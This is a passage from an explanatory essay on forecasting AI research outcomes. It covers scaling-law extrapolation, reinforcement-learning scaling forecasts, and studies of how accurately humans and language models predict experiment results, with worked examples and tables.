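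### Extending a curve

This method has worked best for language models. Their error in training, called the loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training compute. A common form is:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains at any amount of compute because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest of the loss is reducible, and b determines how fast it shrinks as C grows.

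Suppose, with invented numbers, that L0 is 1.7 and a trial run has a reducible error of 1.0, for a total loss of 2.70. If b is 0.05, using 1,000 times more compute multiplies the reducible error by 1000^(−0.05), or 0.71, so the predicted loss is 1.7 + 0.71 = 2.41. If b is actually 0.03, the reducible error falls only to 0.81 and the loss to 2.51. The improvement is about a third smaller than predicted, and reaching 2.41 would take 100,000 times the trial's compute instead of 1,000.

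| Compute, relative to the trial run | L0 = 1.7, b = 0.05 | L0 = 1.7, b = 0.03 | L0 = 2.0, b = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.51 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.36 | 2.27 |

A second trial run with a hundredth of the compute would easily distinguish the first two curves. It would probably not distinguish the first from the third, because chance differences between runs could hide the gap of less than 0.01 between them at that point. Yet those two curves' predictions for a million times more compute differ by almost 0.07.

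The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, it predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI didn't publish the amount of compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the prediction.

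Marin, a project that publishes its models and forecasts, provided a more open test. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that Marin registered a forecast of the final loss before training the largest Delphi model, which used 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. In the invented example, 0.2% would be about 0.005, a twentieth of the gap between the predictions for the two exponents.

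Forecasts like these need careful trial runs. A team has to choose hyperparameters, settings such as how far to adjust the parameters after each round of training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger model well. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 with 4 million.

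Even with thorough tuning, L0 was hard to estimate. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeated their fit with separate sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the trial data but had very different values of L0. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two network designs that rescale their intermediate values in different places. The design that did worse in the trials appeared to win eventually if each design had its own L0, but never caught up if both had the same one. A forecaster who simply extended the two curves would therefore have chosen between the designs mostly on the basis of noise.

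### From loss to test scores

Most people want to know what a model will be able to do, which its loss doesn't directly measure. OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to fit a similar curve to the average of −log(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem.

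OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method needed problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts, so it predicted how much a skill the small models already had would improve. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 did well. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

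In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often test scores follow a regular trend. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

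The 39% figure measures how well a line fits the results of existing models, not how well it predicts the results of a larger one. A task with a sudden but regular improvement failed the test, though a different curve might have predicted that improvement. Some apparent irregularity also came from the choice of models. Scores on the reading test BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models but showed one in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

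Thresholds are one reason scores are harder to predict than loss. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Accuracy at each step improves gradually, but a forecaster who sees only final scores may find them all near zero, with no visible trend.

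Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces it to the probability a model gives to wrong options. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while its probability for one wrong option rises from 15% to 35%, the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of all the options.

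Changing the data can also alter the relation between loss and score. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on web text, but the C4 models seemed to when they measured it on computer code. Not every change has this effect. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, fell on the same curve.

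### Better forecasts of test scores

Several groups have since improved these predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute, without predicting the loss first. Its formula is −log(Q) = A / C^α, where Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. The team tested it on 12 benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. They fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so the method can't predict when a model will first begin to succeed.

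Other methods use more information than the final score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used measures tied to the task to predict a model's accuracy about 18 times further into its training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a forecast based on loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how scores would develop, instead of choosing a formula in advance. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

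van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the near-zero scores by making the test easier. They gave small models part of a worked solution, or hid some of its words, and varied how much help each model received. Without help, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until they reached about 10^22 FLOP. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

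More help affected scores much as more compute did, so van Adrichem and colleagues could fit one formula to both and then set the help to zero. In another version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. This version predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within three points, using only models with at most 10^20 FLOP. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced its error only to 12 points.

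Across GSM8K and two harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These tests are especially difficult for small models, so ordinary curves should do better on easier tests, as they did at Apple. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints, and a laboratory attempting something nobody has done may have neither.

### A "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning?

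People have used both analogy and measurement to forecast the results of reinforcement learning for language models. In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of the company Mechanize drew an analogy with GPT-3 in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, the best results usually came from training a general language model and then training it again for each task. GPT-3 showed that a much larger model could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. The three thought reinforcement learning was still at the stage before GPT-3, because laboratories trained models on narrow sets of tasks and the resulting skills often failed on others. They expected training on thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

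Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. This stage of training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A run with a thousand times more compute, roughly the size of the largest known training run, would need about 6,000 years of tasks if the model repeated each task as often as R1 did. They rounded this to 10,000 years because future training methods might differ.

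People had already written GPT-3's training text for other reasons, but somebody has to build the tasks for reinforcement learning and a way to score them. Barnett and colleagues proposed having models recreate existing software, where the test of success is clear because the copy must behave exactly like the original. They acknowledged that good tests are hard to write and that most programming isn't copying. Mechanize was hiring engineers to build such environments, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast. The estimate of 10,000 years was calculated from a finished project, but the claim that the resulting skills would be general rests mostly on the analogy with GPT-3.

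In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, letting a model use 100 times more compute while answering typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training compute.

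Ord then compared this with the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more compute when the model answers. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

The early gains had still required little extra compute, because laboratories started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose the first stage of training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. If both stages use 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought leading laboratories were close to this point in October 2025, and that one more tenfold increase would end the period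 when scaling reinforcement learning brought progress for little extra compute.

The millionfold figure is very uncertain. It comes mainly from one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from one of the charts. It is also the square of an earlier estimate, which magnifies any error. If 300 times more computation when answering were enough to match a GPT step, rather than 1,000 times, the figure would be 90,000 instead of a million.

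Ord's analysis also conflicts only partly with Mechanize's forecast. Ord and Mechanize both consider reinforcement learning good value until its cost approaches that of the first stage. By Ord's rule, Mechanize's thousandfold increase would help about as much as using 30 times more computation when answering, a large gain but well short of a GPT step. However, Barnett and colleagues expected the main benefit to come from the variety of tasks, which scores on one mathematics competition can't measure.

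### Measuring reinforcement learning directly

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the question with experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of answers that were correct:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

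R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the rise is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the predicted curves.

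Doubling the compute is a modest test of a forecast, especially late in training. Suppose R0 is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The score is then 56.4% after 50,000 hours and 58.1% after 100,000, so a forecaster who predicted no change would be off by less than two points. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems set aside from the collection they used for training, so the close match is good evidence that the run would continue normally but weaker evidence about new kinds of task.

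The curves were more useful for choosing between methods. Some methods that looked better early had lower ceilings, and Khatri and colleagues could often see this before a run ended. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Ord's forecast may not hold after a change like this, because his rule describes the methods behind OpenAI's charts, and better methods could have a different curve.

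Later tests included problems outside the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the early results almost equally well. After that, the mathematics model stayed closer to the line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

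The wider effects of training were even harder to foresee. Cheng and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one got better and the other got worse. Adding coding problems helped with coding but didn't produce a general improvement. These experiments were far smaller and less varied than the training Mechanize proposed, so they don't refute its forecast, but they make it risky to assume that success on the training tasks will spread to others.

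Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to game-playing systems in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) and extended their forecasts to 100 times more compute. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate because points in a game aren't proportional to what a system has learned. The researchers instead had pairs of agents play the same levels separately, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. In the survival game Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 rating points, enough for the stronger agent to win about 78% of these comparisons. Their largest agent also set a new record for the game.

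A forecast of this rating doesn't directly predict the score or which parts of the game the agent will master. Zheng and colleagues also found a range of budgets in Craftax where the best network size fell as compute rose, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every reinforcement learning environment.

Language models have kept improving since 2025, but we can't tell from this whether reinforcement learning has had its GPT-3 moment. Laboratories publish too little about their training to show how much of the improvement came from more varied tasks, longer reasoning or better methods.

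### When the recipe changes

Trial runs are most useful when the full project will use the same recipe and a small version already works. A curve fitted to AlphaStar's early self-play couldn't have predicted the gains from the league, and one fitted to earlier language models couldn't have predicted the gains from reasoning models. Much of the scaling evidence for Kokotajlo's OmegaStar also came from language models, which used a different recipe.

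A fixed recipe doesn't justify extending a curve indefinitely. To check how far a curve can be extended, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters. It then left out every run of one size, refitted the law and predicted the missing results. The paper treats the error at 680 million parameters as the minimum to expect in forecasts for models with one or two billion.

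The laboratory planning a system for the new team strategy game could likewise train versions with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of its budget, tune each one, and rate them all against the same opponents. If the ratings of the first two predict the third well, the laboratory has some evidence for extending the trend to the full budget. Each version's share of the human recordings would need to be proportional to its budget. If the small versions used all 100,000 matches, the trend might not show the point at which the larger system runs short of examples.

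If the small versions lose every game, the laboratory has no curve to extend. It could make the task easier, perhaps by starting the small versions in positions where a human team was about to win, and check whether their results improve with compute. If they still can't win, the laboratory can't tell from the trial runs whether more compute would help or the method is wrong, and would again have to rely on comparisons with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

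## How well can people and language models predict an experiment before it is run?

Researchers can usually think of more experiments than they can run. Even the small trial runs for the team strategy game would involve hundreds of plausible combinations of network, data and settings. Several research groups have measured how well people and language models can pick out promising experiments from their descriptions.

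### Choosing the better of two ideas

The simplest question to score is which of two ideas will work better. Wen and colleagues built pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its own rules. In the version of the study with 1,585 test pairs, both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings. Wen and colleagues labeled the idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model extracted the ideas and results, and students then checked the test pairs against the papers. They found that 11% of the labels were wrong in the first round of cross-checks and 2.5% in the fourth.

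The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a program that found and summarised related papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. However, they tested each model on every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Guessing independently each time would succeed on only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4.1 may have had some predictive ability even without the extra training.

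To compare language models with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each of 45 pairs went to five researchers who knew the topic, and they took about nine minutes per prediction.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked after scoring | 27 | 60.0% |
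| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system got 29 pairs right, seven more than the experts' majority vote. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the system could predict these pairs better than chance, but weak evidence of how accurately.

The experts don't seem to have agreed with each other much. Each agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But the majority includes the expert's own vote, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

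A model can also score well because the result is in its training data or its input. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The search program could find only papers from before that date, and the summaries of the ideas left out the results. Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could also score well by choosing the newer idea. However, the system was about as accurate when the older idea won.

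Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. The system was correct 81.3% of the time on average when a shortcut gave the right answer, and 68.5% when it gave the wrong one. The system's choices are therefore somewhat related to these shortcuts, but no single one explains its success.

The most convincing protection against leaks was to test the system on unpublished ideas. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 new ideas for prompting language models, which took an average of 103.4 hours each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and had 33 pairs after removing ties. The system picked the better method in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Because every pair included an existing method, always picking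 that method could also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared complete programs instead of ideas. They made 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks, then asked two language models which program in each pair would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Each program appears in about 41 pairs on average, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

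The models used information about the data. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7% when given only the task and the code, and 61.3% when also given a written analysis of the data. With an analysis of the wrong data instead, it scored only 56.8%.

Even running both programs doesn't always show which is better. Developers normally check a program on held-out validation data before the final test. In this study, the program with the better validation score won the final test only 72.2% of the time. Predicting the winner took seconds and improved on guessing by about half as much as using validation scores, which took hours of computing.

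When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to pick the best of five programs instead of the better of two, its accuracy fell to 31.1%. Accuracy from guessing would also fall, from 50% to 20%. The agreement between the predicted and actual order was about the same for lists of two to five programs, so the model seems to have been equally weak at ranking them all, and its accuracy fell because the task got harder. Zheng and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the model can't keep its judgments consistent over longer lists.

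### Judging by opinion or by results

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgments of research proposals with expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Other models then had to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals. The team relied on expert opinion because much safety research concerns future systems, or questions that no simple test can settle, such as whether a model is being deceptive.

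The researchers' first scores agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences. Keeping only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of these, with a margin of about ten points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

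A higher score on this test would show that a model shared the researchers' preferences, but those preferences could be wrong. In the test by Wen and colleagues, a majority of experts picked the winning idea only about half the time. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 expert researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written either by another expert or by a language model. Experts had rated the models' ideas as more novel beforehand, but according to Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out.

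Kanke's own study also compares judgments with results. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments based on them. For each experiment, the model that proposed it set a threshold for the result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the experiment against its other proposals. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones. This avoids a common gap in the evidence, because researchers who run only their favourite ideas cannot tell whether the others would have done better.

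The models' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The first copy therefore gained no clear advantage from searching the literature and working on the problem. Three models, two of them also among the six, acted as auditors and picked the most valuable experiment in each set. The proposing model's first choice matched theirs more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first.

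Different thresholds make these forecasts hard to compare. Four of the proposals on one paper tested whether a language model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. The three proposals that required a difference of five percentage points passed, but the fourth required eight and failed. A forecaster who gives such an experiment a low probability of "success" may doubt the idea, or may only think its threshold is too high.

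### How large will the change be?

Predicting which idea will do better doesn't show by how much, which matters when one idea costs ten times as much as another. Kanke cites Park and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can predict an experiment's numerical result from its description. Bansal and colleagues tested such predictions on changes to small machine learning programs. They measured each change's effect in standard deviations (σ), which let them combine tasks with very different scores. They analysed 269 of their 288 ideas, leaving out those whose runs failed or for which a model returned no usable prediction.

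Bansal and colleagues measured each model's accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the results that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. R² is 1 when predictions and results fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest yields on average √R² times the gain from the best idea. That is 70% of the gain for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models.

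One successful prediction was on a task about an online forum where people ask strangers for free pizza. The program had to predict which requests would succeed, and Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input for whether the data included the name of someone who gave a pizza. This input would often reveal the answer, which is presumably why Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ. The actual improvement was 2.75σ. Kimi K3 predicted that the same change would make the score worse.

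Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for programs that detect abusive comments but 0.39 for programs that recognise dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tables of numbers to 0.02 on one involving leaves. A laboratory that tested a model's predictions on one task could therefore learn very little about how much to trust them on another.

More reasoning helped the better models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while Kimi K3's hardly changed. Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas and found no sign that they were.

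### Do models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues also fitted a line for each model, plotting the predicted changes against the actual changes. The slope was below 1 for all five models. For Opus 5.5 it was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2σ went with a predicted improvement of only about 1.2σ. They conclude that the models systematically underestimate the size of changes.

A good forecaster who is uncertain should also have a slope below 1, so that conclusion doesn't follow from the slope. Suppose a forecaster can divide four ideas into a good pair and a bad pair, but can't tell the ideas within a pair apart. The good ideas change the score by +2 and 0, and the bad ones by 0 and −2. The best available forecast is +1 for each good idea and −1 for each bad one. These forecasts are half the size of the two large changes, but forecasting +2 and −2 instead would double the total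 squared error.

In general, if P is the predicted change and A is the actual one:

slope = Cov(P, A) / Var(A)

R² = Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) × Var(A))

Var measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov measures how much two quantities vary together. A forecaster is ideally hedged if, among all the ideas with a given prediction, the average result equals that prediction. Then Cov(P, A) equals Var(P), and both formulas reduce to Var(P) / Var(A). The slope therefore equals R², as in the example, where both are 0.5.

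Opus 5.5's predictions were too extreme, because its slope of 0.61 is higher than its R² of 0.49. To correct them, we can fit the line the other way round, which gives the slope of the actual change (A) against the predicted change (P). This slope is Cov(P, A) / Var(P), which equals R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. Opus 5.5's predictions should therefore be shrunk by about a fifth. The paper by Bansal and colleagues doesn't include this calculation or the correction factors in the table, but both use only its published figures.

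| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Correction factor (R² / slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five factors are below 1. Kimi K3 made the smallest predictions relative to the actual changes, but its predictions were so weakly related to the results that they should have been even smaller.

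Chance differences between runs don't explain this. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so chance makes the actual changes vary more widely, which lowers the measured slope. If a fifth of the variation came from chance, a forecaster who knew every idea's true effect would have a slope of only 0.8. But that forecaster's R² would also be 0.8, so the correction factor would be 1.

Bansal and colleagues are right that, in hindsight, most of the largest changes were larger than predicted. But a laboratory choosing its next experiment has only the predictions, and should expect the ideas with the largest predicted gains to yield less than predicted on average. The factor of 0.80 is an average over eight very different tasks, so the right correction for any one of them may be larger or smaller.

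### How much of the error is noise?

*TasteVal* estimates how much of a forecaster's error comes from chance differences between runs, which nobody could have predicted. Its test used 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had proposed while working on four research tasks. For each one, a model read the description, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the experiment's score.

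TasteVal divides each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. If the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52, they changed by 0.04 and then by 0.02, or 0.03 on average. A prediction that missed the next score by 0.015 would have a scaled error of 0.5. Scaled errors above 2 count as 2, so a few very bad predictions can't dominate the average.

| Forecaster | Average scaled error |
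|---|---|
| Predicts that the last score will repeat | 0.608 |
| Predicts the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Knows each experiment's true average score | 0.211 |

The last row is the noise floor. The researchers estimated it by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random starting values and measuring how much the scores varied. They found that the models' error was about 0.41, which closes half the gap between the first row and the floor, or about 43% of the gap if measured from the second row, which is harder to beat. The true floor is probably somewhat higher, because the repeats used the same code, and another programmer could have implemented the same description differently. The models may therefore be closer to the limit than calculated here.

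The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve TasteVal fitted. Nobody tested the human experts on the same predictions, so the results don't show whether models are already ahead of them.

People did seem better at handling noise in the main part of TasteVal, where humans and models chose a series of experiments. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake random variation for a real improvement.

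Writing down predictions may also help a model choose experiments. The researchers made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it often recorded a numerical prediction in advance, along with the results that would make it stop a run early. This version needed less computing to reach the same score and was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the original. But the plausible range for that estimate was 0.86 to 2.18, and the extra thinking could have helped in other ways.

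### Learning from completed experiments

Most of these tests relied mainly on what a model already knew. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to show a model the results of other experiments, which is the most direct test of reasoning from completed work to untried work. They collected 2,653 records, each containing a starting system, a change to it and the result. The records came from nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, teaching models mathematics and making a model run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of new changes with and without seeing these records.

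They scored the predictions with Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and actual order of the changes. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The last column of the table converts the correlation into a rough chance of picking the better of two changes, assuming predictions and results follow bell curves.

| Records available to the model | Spearman correlation | Approximate chance of picking the better of two |
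|---|---|---|
| Same-setting test: none | 0.506 | 67% |
| Same-setting test: records from the same setting | 0.774 | 79% |
| Other-settings test: none | 0.628 | 72% |
| Other-settings test: records from four other settings | 0.729 | 77% |

Wang and colleagues found that records from the same setting helped in all five settings they tested. Records from other settings gave a smaller average gain. These records raised the correlation in all five settings used for that test, but in two the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

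Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the worst model with records ranked the changes better than the best model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest level increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.892.

Wang and colleagues also tried a mechanical form of analogy, which found the past changes with descriptions most similar to the new one and predicted their median effect. With records from the same setting, it did better than Opus 5 without records in four of the five cases. With records from other settings, it did worse in all five, and its average correlation was only 0.36.

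One failure involving Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, shows why. Most changes involving Muon had improved results in other settings, so the mechanical rule predicted that a new variant of Muon would also help a small language model called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat already used Muon and couldn't gain from adopting it a second time. Opus 5, given no records, predicted the harm almost exactly. Human recordings greatly improved AlphaStar, but a forecaster could make the same mistake by expecting that improvement again from a plan that already includes such recordings.

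A forecaster can rank experiments well and still make large errors about the size of their effects. Wang and colleagues ran the starting system repeatedly in several settings to see how much its score varied. If changed systems vary as much and the variation follows a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew every true effect would be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

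| Setting | Error without records | Error with records from the same setting | Error from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0293 | 0.0203 | about 0.004 |
| Teaching mathematics (percentage points) | 1.58 | 0.91 | about 0.5 |
| Running a model faster (words or word fragments per second) | 13.19 | 1.34 | about 0.4 |

Bits per byte measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. When results were measured this way, predictions based on the records ranked them very well, with a correlation of 0.90, but the average error was almost five times what noise alone would cause.

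The gains from choosing better experiments can also be small compared with noise. In one test, Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 select three of 16 changes to run, then measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. Records from other settings cut this shortfall by 52%, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte, a difference of about a quarter of the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same system. Small gains can still add up over a long series of experiments. When Opus 5 chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, starting with records from other settings raised the final improvement by an average of 11.6%. Even modest gains can be worth having, because predicting the results of 16 changes cost about 5% as much as running one typical experiment.

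A small model can make good predictions if it is trained on enough past experiments. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters on the code and output of about 497,000 programs for 17 machine learning tasks, then tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. Among programs that produced a validation score, the model's prediction was within 5% of the actual score 78.1% of the time. Copying the score of the most similar past program was that accurate 55.6% of the time, and a much larger DeepSeek model without this training was that accurate 18.6% of the time. On these familiar tasks, even copying a past score worked far better than relying on the larger model's general knowledge.

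### From small experiments to large projects

Ko and colleagues had an average of about 29,000 past programs for each task, and Wang and colleagues drew on 244 records even when they predicted results in a new setting. Nobody has 244 records of projects like AlphaStar, whereas the experiments in Wang's collection used an average of 65 hours on one specialised chip, so collecting hundreds of them was feasible. Wang's settings were also much more alike than large projects are. All five settings in the test that used records from other settings involved training small language models from scratch on text.

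Most of the experiments also had much less room to go wrong than a large project. Bansal and colleagues left out failed runs, and TasteVal asked for predictions only about experiments that a programmer had successfully completed. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a model predicts the score of an idea that somebody has already made work. With a new kind of system, the main risk may be that it doesn't work at all. Ko and colleagues included programs that crashed, and their model correctly predicted whether a program would fail, and with what type of error, 86.4% of the time. But those were short programs for familiar tasks, and a large team's failures are harder to predict from its plan.

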